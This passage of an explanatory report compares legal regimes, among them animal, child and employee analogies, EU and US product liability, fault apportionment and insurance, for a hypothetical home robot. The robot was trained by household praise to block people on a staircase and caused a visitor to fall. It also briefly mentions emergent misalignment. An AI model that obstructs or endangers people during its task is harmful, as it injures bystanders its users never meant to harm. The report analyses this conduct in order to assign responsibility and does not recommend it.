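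In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the judges' rules but kept the distinction. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and if either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. The keeper of such an animal is liable without proof of fault or knowledge, even if the animal does not attack anybody. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press gives the example of an elephant that slips or stumbles. Few people in Britain live with a humanoid robot, and a 30 kg one can fall on somebody, so a new home robot would be a plausible candidate for the dangerous class.

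For every other species, the keeper is liable under section 2(2) if three conditions hold:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics that are unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew about those characteristics.

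What an employee in charge of the animal knows counts as the keeper's own knowledge. The keeper can be liable even if nobody was careless. In a 2021 case published by The National Archives, a rider severely injured when a horse reared and fell on her sued its keeper under section 2(2) alone, without alleging fault.

The words "in particular circumstances" have proved very important. The Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001) concerned horses that panicked one night, escaped from their field and collided with a car on a main road. The trial judge had found the horses normally docile and the fence adequate, so their keepers had not been negligent. The keepers were still liable, because horses bolt when terrified and the keepers knew this about horses in general. The House of Lords upheld the result in 2003, by three votes to two.

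In the stairwell case, the first condition looks easy to meet, since falls on stairs are often serious. The second probably holds too, because in the replay the updated robot seldom blocked the visitor unless the household had trained it, so the habit was unusual for its "species". The third depends on who knew about the habit. The courier complaint would normally be enough to meet it, but only for a buyer who heard the complaint. Telling the chairwoman would not be enough, because she was not employed to look after the robot.

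Even without the complaint, the buyers knew that their robot had blocked a thief. They would argue that stopping thieves is a different characteristic from stopping visitors, and a court might agree. Under *Mirvahedy*, a warning in the manual might answer that argument. If the manual had warned that praising a robot for blocking one person makes it more likely to block others, the buyers would have known how such robots behave in those circumstances, just as the horse owners knew that horses can panic.

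The Act defines a keeper as anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession, which is wider than this report's use of the word. If 1X retains ownership of the robots it rents out, an equivalent rule for robots would make both the company and the subscriber keepers. A trainer who neither owns nor possesses the robot would not be a keeper, however badly she taught it. The Act also exempts keepers from liability to trespassers injured by an animal kept to protect people or property, if it was reasonable to keep it there for that purpose. So if the parcel thief had fallen, his claim might have failed even though the mother's would succeed.

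German law is harsher on pet owners. Under section 833, the keeper must compensate anyone the animal injures, whatever the keeper knew about it. The only exception is for a domestic animal that serves the keeper's occupation, economic activity or subsistence, if the keeper supervised it carefully or the injury would have happened even with careful supervision. Applied to robots, this rule would have the odd result that a care home could avoid paying by showing that its staff were careful, but a retired couple with a companion robot could not. The three buyers would probably be treated like pet owners, since doing the laundry at home is unlikely to count as an economic activity.

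Under Article 56 of Switzerland's *Code of Obligations* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1911), an animal's keeper is liable for the damage it causes unless he proves that he took all due care or that such care would not have prevented the damage. He can also recover the money from anyone who provoked the animal. Under a similar rule for robots, a teenager who had clapped for weeks whenever the robot startled people might have to repay the buyers, if a court treated gradual encouragement as provocation.

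### Children

Under English law, parents are liable for an injury their child causes only if they were negligent themselves, for example by leaving a loaded air rifle where a small boy could get it.

In Germany, section 832 of the Civil Code reverses the burden of proof. Parents must pay for damage their child unlawfully causes unless they show that they supervised the child properly or that the damage would have happened even with proper supervision. The same applies to anyone who takes on supervision by contract, such as a nanny.

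Article 714 of the Japanese Civil Code is similar but applies when the child is too young to understand responsibility. In a case resembling the stairwell accident, an 11-year-old was practising free kicks in a school playground when the ball went into the road. A motorcyclist in his eighties swerved to avoid it, fell, and later died. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the parents were not liable because kicking a ball at a goal in a playground is not normally dangerous and they had brought the boy up in the usual way. The buyers could not rely on the same reasoning if they had cheered their robot for blocking people on a staircase.

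French parents have a much weaker defence. In the *Bertrand* case of 1997, a 12-year-old cyclist had collided with a motorcyclist, and France's highest civil court held that good supervision could not excuse the father. Only the victim's own fault or *force majeure*, an outside event that nobody could foresee or resist, could excuse him. The buyers might argue that the update was *force majeure*, but this would probably fail because updates arrive regularly and the buyers had agreed to receive them.

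### Employees

Under vicarious liability, an English employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act if it was closely enough connected with the work, even if the employer was not at fault. The connection can be loose. In 2016, the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable after a petrol station attendant followed a customer to his car and beat him. In 2020, the same court held that Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who put colleagues' payroll data online, because he was pursuing a private vendetta.

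The buyers' robot has no grudges, but the scope of its job is unclear. Although they bought it for housework, an employer who rewards a cleaner for tackling intruders can hardly claim that the next tackle was outside the cleaner's job.

A more basic difficulty is that an employer is liable only for a wrong the employee has committed. English courts cannot find a robot negligent, so they would have to decide whether a human porter who behaved the same way would have been careless. A porter who steps in front of a visitor on the stairs would fail that test. A robot that mistakes a shadow for a person is harder to judge, because no porter makes that sort of mistake.

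Under section 831, German employers, unlike English ones, do not have to pay if they took reasonable care in choosing the employee and, where the job called for it, in managing the work. This defence has limits. In a 1956 case listed in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a pedestrian slipped on a snowy path. The owner had left the sanding to his ground-floor tenants, here a 76-year-old widow, and his manager had three blocks to look after. The court held the owner liable because nobody had supervised the work adequately. In another German judgment, translated by the University of Texas School of Law, the judges said that an employer must set up a system of controls and is negligent if the organisation is defective. A housing cooperative has much the same defect if it lets a robot use the stairs but assigns nobody to receive complaints.

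Vicarious liability applies directly when the person controlling or training the robot is an employee. If a 1X expert steers a NEO into a guest, the company is responsible for its operator as it would be for any other employee. If a nurse teaches a care home's robot to hurry slow patients along the corridor, the care home is responsible for the nurse. Both employers could be liable under existing law.

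### Handing over the robot

Roman law offered owners a cheaper option. When an enslaved person or an animal caused damage, the owner could hand the offender over to the victim instead of paying compensation. This was called noxal surrender. Heads of households could also surrender their children, until the emperor Justinian abolished that in the sixth century. The objection that noxal surrender treats people as property does not apply to robots, which are property.

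If the damage is *D* and the robot is worth *V*, a sensible owner loses only the smaller of the two:

loss to the owner = min(*D*, *V*)

Suppose the buyers' robot cost $20,000 and is now worth $12,000. If the mother's losses come to $8,000, the buyers pay and keep the robot. If her losses come to $60,000, they hand it over, leaving her $48,000 short and with a used robot that tends to block people on stairs. The keeper of a very cheap robot would lose almost nothing, however much damage it caused, and a subscriber, who doesn't own the robot, would have nothing to surrender.

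Two details of the Roman rule are more useful than the surrender itself. A slave owner who knew the slave was about to do harm and could have prevented it could not surrender the slave instead of paying in full. Liability also passed with the slave to a new owner, who could face a claim for harm done before the sale. Anybody buying a second-hand robot under such a rule would want to see its training record and every complaint about it.

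### Is a robot enough like an animal?

On Science Friday, Darling argued that people compare robots with humans and so end up blaming the machine. If they compared a self-driving car with a horse, she said, they would look for a responsible person, such as the manufacturer or the trainer.

Comparing robots to animals does discourage people from blaming the robot, but it does not place responsibility on the people Darling named. Animal law puts most of the cost on keepers and seldom concerns breeders or trainers. Darling also warned against holding a driver accountable for constantly watching the road when the car does 99% of the work. A keeper who had to pay for whatever an update did to his robot could make the same complaint.

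Enz Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu developed the idea in *Robots as Animals* (2009), proposing that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for its "negligent supervision", as the owner of a domesticated animal is. Danaher quotes the proposal in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The proposed standard is milder than the German rule for pets and closer to the rules for parents, even though the paper compares robots to animals. In a 2010 follow-up, the group distinguished safe robots from dangerous ones and suggested that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous ones, as with dangerous dogs.

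Johnson and Verdicchio agree that somebody should pay but think comparing robots to animals obscures the reason. They would treat robots simply as manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable, and apply strict liability and negligence on that basis.

Danaher replies that the comparison is useful against anyone who claims that a robot's autonomy frees its owner of responsibility, because a horse is autonomous too. He also doubts that natural and artificial things can be separated so clearly. Dogs have been selectively bred for many generations, and robot makers rely on parts and software that other people developed. Knowing how something works also doesn't make a person responsible for it. For example, the biologists who mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* are not responsible for what the worms do.

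Danaher cites the neuroscientist José Delgado, who implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped it mid-charge with a radio transmitter. The law could require every dog owner to carry a similar device, and Danaher thinks the main reason it doesn't is that this would be cruel. How much control we expect owners to have over an animal therefore depends on what we think we owe it.

This defends the analogy as a way of thinking but weakens the case for copying animal law. If switching off or restoring a robot is not cruel, its keeper has options that a dog owner lacks, and a court can expect him to use them. Johnson and Verdicchio's argument is also a better fit for a robot finished at the factory than for one that three amateurs have trained for 14 months.

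Cofone thinks it is a mistake to look for a single analogy, because the best one depends on the machine and the legal question. He compares machines with adults, children, tame and wild animals, corporations and tools on three scales: how much they physically act on the world, how unpredictable and independent they are, and how strongly people treat them as social beings. For liability, he gives most weight to predictability and control.

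Cofone gives the example of a self-driving car that suffers a system failure and drives off a cliff with its passenger. He compares the car to a tame animal and would hold the manufacturer strictly liable, because it owns the driving software and can prevent failures most cheaply. He rejects the comparison with a child because parents mainly have to supervise, whereas a carmaker should design the car carefully beforehand.

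His reasoning has a gap. He says that a dog owner is strictly liable even for a bite nobody expected, but his own footnote explains that this rule comes from modern statutes. Under the traditional rule, the carmaker might not be strictly liable the first time one of its cars drove off a cliff.

Cofone's test gives a different answer for a socially trained robot than for the car. Careful design still matters, but so does supervision after delivery, which is what he thought made the child a poor comparison for a car. The answer may also change over time, because the manufacturer can predict the robot best on the day of delivery, but a year later only the people who live with it know what they have praised and whom it has stopped.

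### Where the comparisons fail

A robot manufacturer can change the behavior of nearly all its robots overnight with an update, for better or worse, which no breeder can do with spaniels. A keeper's long experience with his robot may then be out of date, so a rule based on what he knew can treat him unfairly. He may not know about a new danger, or he may know about an old one that the manufacturer has fixed.

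Strict liability for a robot's keeper could let the manufacturer avoid paying for harm it helped cause, unless the keeper can recover what he paid. Animals have no manufacturer, so this problem does not arise with them. Section 840 of the German Civil Code offers a model. Several people who are liable for the same damage each owe the victim the full amount. But if one is liable only as an animal's keeper and a third party is also responsible, the third party bears the whole cost as between the two. Under such a rule, the mother could collect from the buyers, and the buyers could recover the money from a manufacturer whose careless update had contributed to the damage.

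Children take on legal responsibility as they grow up. In Germany, a child under seven is not responsible for damage, and from seven until 18 it depends on whether the child understood enough to recognise that responsibility. Parents' duty to supervise ends as the young person takes over. A robot's age does not relieve its keepers in the same way, and they might have to supervise a 20-year-old machine as closely as a new one. There is also less reason to be lenient with them than with parents. Society needs people to have children, and parents cannot return a difficult child or restore an earlier version. A robot's keepers can end a subscription or restore an earlier copy, and they do not have to teach the robot a task such as guarding the stairs in the first place.

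### The stairwell case under each rule

No legislature appears to have adopted the animal, child or employee model for robots, and courts may be reluctant to do so on their own. In a German judgment translated by the University of Texas School of Law, the judges treated section 833 as a special exception to the requirement of fault and declined to apply no-fault rules for other dangerous things to the case before them. Of the claims in the table below, the mother could bring only negligence today. The other rows treat the robot as if it were the buyers' animal, child or employee.

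| Rule | Who pays | What the mother must prove | Does the courier complaint matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any buyer who was careless, and perhaps the cooperative | Duty, breach, causation and damage | Yes, as the best evidence of carelessness |
| Dangerous species, England | The buyers | The robot caused her injury | No |
| Other animal, England | Each buyer who knew of the habit | Likely or severe harm, an unusual characteristic, and knowledge of it | Yes, usually decisive |
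| Pet, Germany | The buyers | The robot caused her injury | No |
| Child, Germany and Japan | The buyers, unless they prove proper supervision | The robot wrongfully caused her injury | Yes, it undermines their defence |
| Child, France | The buyers | The robot caused her injury | No |
| Employee, England | The buyers | A wrong closely connected with the robot's tasks | Only as evidence of what those tasks had become |
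| Noxal surrender, Rome | The buyers, up to the robot's value | The robot wrongfully caused her injury | Yes, owners who knew must pay in full |

The strict rules are best for the mother, because she would not need to find out what three strangers had taught their robot or what they had heard about a courier. But careful buyers would pay as much as careless ones, and they might reasonably conclude that a robot on the stairs was not worth having. Losing a robot that catches the occasional parcel thief would not matter much, but losing one that carries an elderly resident's shopping might.

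The English rule for tame animals has a worse problem, because it depends on what the keeper actually knew. A keeper who discourages complaints is better off than one who asks the neighbours every month how the robot behaves. Negligence avoids this, because people are also liable for what they should have found out, but the mother would have to prove what happened inside another household.

The German and Japanese rules for parents seem to suit a socially trained robot best. The buyers know what they praised, they control the robot's logs, and they can keep a notebook. If they had to prove proper supervision, they would have a reason to keep the logs and notebook before anybody got hurt. The weakness is that a household with good records might owe the mother nothing for her broken wrist, and she would then have to seek compensation from the manufacturer or through insurance.

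## Legal liability of the manufacturer when the robot keeps learning, and insurance

If the three buyers can prove that they supervised the robot properly, or if they have no money, the visiting mother will turn to the company that made it. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defect in its product causes, even if nobody at the company was careless. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

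It is hard to prove that a socially trained robot was defective. Under the European directive of 1985, courts judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on sale, and the manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist then. This works well for a kettle with a loose handle, which either left the factory that way or was damaged later. But the stairwell robot changed while it was working normally, and in the invented replay most of the blocking appeared only after household training.

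The manufacturer's lawyer would say that the defect is the blocking, which appeared long after the sale. The mother's lawyer would instead blame the learning software, which was in the robot on the day it arrived and turned praise for stopping one man into a habit of stopping other people.

### How the new European directive treats learning

The European Union's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 rules and makes the mother's argument much easier to make. It treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and Article 7 requires courts to consider "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour.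 Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the articles but cannot override them.

This doesn't make every harmful lesson a defect. The standard is the safety that the public at large may expect. If a buyer teaches the robot to carry hot soup and a guest runs into it, a court might find that the robot met that standard. But most people would expect a household robot not to stand in a stranger's way on a staircase, even if its owners had cheered it for doing so.

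The manufacturer would not escape liability by arguing that the buyers misused the robot. The directive counts misuse as foreseeable if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and gives the behaviour of children as an example. People will predictably praise a robot that stops a thief. A warning in the manual would not protect the company either, because it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. On Hilbert's account, a clear warning could shift much of the moral responsibility to the buyers, but it would do much less to reduce the manufacturer's liability under the directive.

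Under the directive, manufacturers can also be liable for some defects that appear after the sale. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the company can supply software updates, whether or not it sends any. During that time, the company cannot avoid liability by proving that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect comes from its software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification. Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms. The rule applies even to a robot like the Familiar that does all its computing on board, provided its maker can still update it.

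If a company stops updating its older robots to avoid this liability but keeps the technical means to update them, it probably still has control. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but its definition of control refers to the *ability* to supply them.

A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was within the manufacturer's control. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company's own engineers knew. The defence is harder to use when a robot applies a lesson to similar situations, because researchers have known for decades that learning software does this. It fits emergent misalignment better, but since that finding was published in 2025, a manufacturer that still controls its robots can hardly call it undiscoverable. Member states may remove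 this defence for particular kinds of product.

The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot went on the market. If, in its eleventh year, a robot learns to block people, an injured person may be too late to claim, even though the dangerous behaviour is new.

### Is teaching a modification?

The manufacturer might argue that the buyers had turned its robot into a different product. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If the buyers met this test, they would owe compensation even if they were not at fault.

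Product-safety rules may set their own threshold for a substantial modification. Where they don't, the change has to meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Teaching the robot where the cups go meets neither condition. Fourteen months of praise that turn a household helper into something like a doorman might meet both, if the manufacturer never considered that possibility. Under the directive, learning can amount to a substantial modification, since recital 40 mentions such modifications "due to the continuous learning of an AI system".

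The buyers would still probably not count as manufacturers. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and a company that sells a robot as teachable has consented to teaching. The definitions of "making available" and "putting into service" also require a commercial activity, and three neighbours who use their own robot at home are not in business.

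So the manufacturer gains little from calling local training a modification. If the training is ordinary use, the company is liable for a robot that became dangerous in ordinary use. If it is a substantial modification within the company's control, Article 11 prevents the company from using the defence that the defect arose later. Leaving "owners may teach it to obstruct people" out of the risk assessment would not help, because the training would then be more likely to count as a substantial modification and the omission would not put it outside the company's control.

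The answer changes when someone goes beyond the teaching the manufacturer allowed, or does it as a business.

| What happens | Who probably counts as the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The buyers praise the robot for 14 months | The original company |
| The original company's update turns a housework robot into a guard | The original company |
| A buyer installs unapproved software that removes a safety limit | The original company, but it may have a defence if that software caused the injury |
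| A firm retrains used robots as shop guards and sells them | The firm, for defects connected with the retraining |

The third row is the worst for the mother. The buyer does not become a manufacturer, because she does not supply the robot to anyone, and the original company can argue that it never consented to the software. That would leave a negligence claim against the buyer.

The two sides might swap arguments when the robot is old. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for claims, so someone injured in the eleventh year would want to show that continuous learning had made the robot a new product. The manufacturer would then argue that the robot had only learned as intended.

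### Evidence the mother cannot see

She needs the logs, the old software and the update to run the replay, and Article 9 can help her get them. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the recitals envisage the manufacturer creating new documents that compile what it holds. Trade secrets are protected, but the manufacturer cannot use them to refuse all disclosure.

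The court presumes that the robot was defective if the company fails to disclose what it must, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Such safety rules can include a legal requirement to keep logs. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that steps in front of a visitor is a less clear case, because from the landing it may look as if it is doing its job.

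The court must also presume a defect or causal link if she shows that it is likely and the technology is so complicated that proving it would be excessively difficult, even after disclosure. She doesn't have to explain how the robot's software works or why it is hard to explain.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It might produce the replay to show that the base model with the update rarely blocked anyone. That would be strong evidence against a fault in the base model alone, but weak evidence against a fault in how the robot learns, because the same replay shows the robot blocking people far more often after the household trained it.

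The buyers' notebook is harder to obtain. Article 9 requires the claimant and the defendant to disclose evidence to each other but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the mother sues only the company, the directive may not require the people who know why the robot received praise to tell her anything.

It also covers only some kinds of harm. Her wrist injury qualifies, as would medically recognised psychological injury or damage to her private property. Reputational harm alone does not. In Stanford HAI's example, an artificial companion posted lies about a colleague, who would have to sue on another legal basis. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as the makers of NEO and the Unitree robots are, the injured person can also sue the importer. No contract can exclude the liability, so the terms of a robot subscription could not remove the mother's claim.

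### Where and when the rules apply

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot sold the next day would reach 14 months of household training in February 2028 at the earliest. Earlier robots stay under the 1985 rules, so the two systems will run side by side for a time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out.

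Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by the same December date. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted a law by June 2026. Ten others, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts, which already differed in places although the directive allows almost no deviation. In a country that misses the deadline, the mother could not normally rely on the directive itself against a private company, but she could ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

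Jones Day also warns that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. The directive's text supports this for substantial modifications, because it treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten-year period, which suggests that they don't bring an older robot under the new rules either.

None of this helps her much against the buyers or the cooperative. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. Against private users, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered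 with how the system operated, or had been required and able to set the conditions of its operation and had failed to do so. Lawyers could have disputed whether 14 months of praise was material interference.

Switzerland is outside the EU, and its Product Liability Act of 1993 follows the old EU directive. Under that act, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. If the staircase were in Basel, the mother would have to show that the learning software was already defective on the day of sale. In Germany, once the new rules apply, she could also rely on defects the robot developed later, while the manufacturer still controlled the software.

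### Design defects and warnings in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. An injured person can claim that the product was badly designed, that the particular unit was made incorrectly, or that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* argues that none of these claims fits a home robot cleanly. It questions which "design" the injured person would be challenging if the robot's decision-making changes after the purchase.

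In a design defect claim, the design can reasonably be taken to be the way the robot learns from praise, which the manufacturer chose and which is the same in every unit. Many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost.

The earlier negligence example put the expected loss from a robot that wrongly blocks one stranger in a hundred at $780 a year. Suppose the company has sold 20,000 robots and one household in 500 teaches its robot this habit. That makes 40 robots:

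40 × $780 = $31,200 a year

The expected loss over five years is $156,000. If $50,000 of engineering work would stop the robot from learning to obstruct people, and few customers would miss the feature, the safer design looks reasonable and failing to adopt it looks like a defect. These figures are invented, but they show why the manufacturer's position differs from the buyers'. Each buyer could reasonably think that their own robot was unlikely to pick up the habit, but the company should expect about 40 robots to do so.

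Failure to warn is often easier to prove. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) explains that the injured person must show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a risk and did not communicate it adequately, but need not show a flaw in the engineering. The buyers might have read the manual, though the mother never would have. Her lawyer would have to persuade a jury that a plain sentence about how praise spreads would have led the buyers to keep the robot off the stairs. Many states also recognise a duty to warn after the sale, so similar complaints from a dozen other buildings could oblige the company to write to every owner.

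Supplying a robot by subscription might once have helped a company avoid strict liability, because courts applied that standard to sellers of products and judged service providers by negligence. Legal 500 reports that courts have become more willing to apply product liability to software and to robots supplied as a service. In March 2026, for example, a Los Angeles jury found Meta liable for $6 million over the design of its algorithm.

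### California and the robot that acted alone

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The provision began as Assembly Bill 316. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced its signing on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date.

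The three verbs cover more than manufacturers. The buyers used the robot, and their training arguably modified it, so they, like the company, cannot claim that it decided by itself to block the mother. In civil cases, the statute rules out a crude version of the responsibility gap, in which everybody blames the machine.

Section 1714.46 does not make anyone liable who would not have been liable before. It leaves defendants free to offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists the comparative fault of other people or organisations. The buyers can still argue that they could not have known. A lawyer may therefore reuse much of the forbidden defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would learn, rather than that the robot acted on its own. Judges will have to decide how much the two arguments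 differ. The foreseeability argument at least allows for evidence about what the defendant knew, which would include the courier's complaint.

### Who bears the trainers' share

Suppose the mother's losses come to €50,000. A court finds all three parties liable and assigns 50% to the manufacturer, 35% to the trainers and 15% to the cooperative:

Manufacturer: 0.50 × 50,000 = €25,000

Trainers: 0.35 × 50,000 = €17,500

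Cooperative: 0.15 × 50,000 = €7,500

The form of liability matters mainly when the trainers have neither savings nor insurance. If everyone who is liable can pay, the injured person receives the full amount regardless.

Under *several* liability, each party owes only its own share. The mother collects €32,500 (€25,000 plus €7,500) and bears the remaining €17,500 herself.

Under *joint and several* liability, she gets the full €50,000 from whoever can pay, and the trainers' €17,500 falls on the other two. German law spreads such a shortfall among the remaining debtors, here in the ratio 50 to 15:

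Manufacturer: 17,500 × 50/65 ≈ €13,462

Cooperative: 17,500 × 15/65 ≈ €4,038

Under a rule without this adjustment, a manufacturer that had paid everything could recover only the cooperative's original €7,500 and would bear the rest.

| The trainers cannot pay | Manufacturer bears | Cooperative bears | Mother bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability only | €25,000 | €7,500 | €17,500 |
| Joint and several, shortfall shared | €38,462 | €11,538 | €0 |
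| Joint and several, shortfall left with the manufacturer | €42,500 | €7,500 | €0 |

Joint and several liability makes the cooperative pay over €4,000 more because three of its members cannot pay. This can look unfair to the cooperative, but somebody has to bear the loss, and the mother is the only one of the four who did nothing to cause it.

The EU directive imposes joint and several liability only on businesses in the supply chain, which excludes the buyers. But under Article 13, the acts of a third party do not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the mother can claim all €50,000 from the company if the robot was defective, however badly the buyers trained it. The company may then seek a contribution from them under national law.

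A court may reduce the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was partly at fault. If the person who fell had instead been a buyer who had cheered the robot for blocking people, he might have lost some of his compensation. A court may also reduce liability if someone the injured person is responsible for was at fault, so a father who trips over a robot that his young son taught to ambush people could lose some compensation too.

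California mixes the two systems. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If €20,000 of the mother's loss were economic and €30,000 were not, she would still recover the full €20,000 but would lose the trainers' 35% share of the €30,000, which is €10,500.

In August 2025, a Miami jury applying Florida's rules returned a $329 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, including $200 million in punitive damages, as Legal 500 reports. The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus the punitive damages. The jury evidently thought that a manufacturer could owe a great deal for making misuse possible, even when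 the user misused the machine badly.

### Insurance and compensation funds

If the trainers have insurance, their insurer pays the missing €17,500, which settles the argument over the shortfall. In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider requiring producers or owners of specific categories of robots to take out insurance, much as car owners do. Parliament noted that car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance should take account of everyone potentially responsible along the chain.

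It suggested backing this up with a fund for damage that no policy covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund might get limited liability in return, and a registration number would link each robot to its fund. But a manufacturer that has limited liability and pays a flat contribution could have less reason to spend money on safer learning software. A contribution that rose as a model's accident record worsened would be better.

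The EU has not made any of this compulsory for home robots. The 2024 directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money, for people who cannot get compensation because nobody is liable under the directive or because the liable companies are insolvent. Such a scheme would help if the robot's manufacturer went bankrupt, but not if the robot that hurt someone was not defective.

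Insurers have begun covering humanoid robots without waiting for a law. *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O’Hanlon, 29 October 2026) reports that the insurer Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux are launching what they call Britain's first household policy for these robots. According to Blu Radio's *Lanzan seguro para robots domésticos que cubre daños en casa*, the policy covers accidental damage to the robot, theft, damage to the home and injury to other people, including visitors. Cover for certain sudden damage to the home or its contents is limited to £5,000. The policy also pays to recover or safely switch off a robot after a sudden and unexpected failure. Adrian Flux sets each price individually and expects more humanoids to reach British homes from 2027.

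A robot that loses its balance and falls on the television fits the "sudden and unexpected" condition well, but a habit that three people built up over 14 months is gradual, and after the courier's complaint it is no longer unexpected. The condition applies to recovering the robot and does not necessarily apply to the mother's injury. Blu Radio does not mention taught behaviour, so a buyer should ask before signing whether the injury cover includes it, whether that cover extends to a shared staircase, and what happens if the owner already knew of the habit.

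Adrian Flux's 2016 driverless-car insurance policy covered losses when an update had not been installed within 24 hours of notice, but with a higher excess (the part the owner pays). It also covered accidents in which the driver could have used the manual override after a system failure but did not. A similar clause for robots could cover buyers who failed to switch off their robots when they should have, again with a higher excess. The mother would be compensated, and buyers would still have a reason to act on complaints.

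Policies elsewhere cover different risks. Zhang's (2025) *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* reports that the insurer PICC covers system crashes from algorithmic faults and cyberattacks. Learning from approval need not be an "algorithmic fault", since the software may be working as its designers intended. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* reports that Tokio Marine's Japanese sister company planned to sell robot insurance from November 2026 that includes injury to third parties, at about 20% more than cover for ordinary industrial equipment.

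Robot insurance might be priced the way some car insurance is now. PYMNTS describes how the American insurer Lemonade uses Tesla's data, with the owner's permission, to separate miles driven by a person from miles driven by software, and charges about half as much for the software-driven miles. A robot insurer could charge extra for local training, or give a discount to a household that never lets its robot learn on the stairs. The insurer would need access to the robot's logs, and would learn a good deal about life in the home from them.

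For businesses, several policies may each cover part of the risk, which makes insurance harder to arrange. In Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, Andrew Hill of the broker WTW advises first checking what triggers cover and what the policy excludes, since an autonomous robot can involve cyber, property and liability insurance. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), which concerns software agents, notes that an operator's cover for professional errors generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator. If a care home's robot learned a bad habit from patients, staff might have done nothing wrong, and this kind of policy might not cover the harm.

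Household liability insurance has the same limit. It pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if the buyers were careful and owe the mother nothing, their insurer owes her nothing either. No-fault insurance would close that gap by paying for the injury regardless of who was at fault. *Intelligent no-fault insurance for robots* proposes that the owner pay the first premium when buying the robot, and that the robot stop working if the cover lapses. That would keep uninsured robots out of use, though a robot that stopped halfway up the stairs could be dangerous.

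## Whether the robot itself can be blamed or sanctioned

An insurer could pay for the mother's broken wrist, and she might still be angry with the robot that stepped in front of her. Some residents might want it scrapped. Whether these reactions make sense depends on whether a robot can deserve blame, whether it can have legal duties, and whether doing something to it would help anyone. People easily confuse these questions, but their answers can differ. A company can owe money without being able to feel guilty, and scolding can stop a puppy from chewing shoes whether or not the puppy deserves it.

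### What it takes to deserve blame

The control and knowledge conditions apply to a person's situation. Philosophers usually add conditions on the kind of being that can properly be blamed. It must understand what it is doing and why others object, and it must respond to reasons, so that a good reason to stop would normally make it stop. It must also have something to lose, because blame is meant to hurt, and someone who takes it seriously feels guilty and tries to make amends.

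The stairwell robot had little understanding of what it was doing. No feature in its software represented theft, so it could not have grasped why the buyers were pleased. It may do a little better at responding to reasons. If a resident had called down "that's my mum, let her through", a robot with a language model might have moved aside, though a human porter would have thought of that possibility without being told. The robot also seems to have nothing to lose from a sanction. The Familiar has a simulated emotional state, but nobody has shown that it suffers when a value in that state is low.

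### A robot that follows the rules

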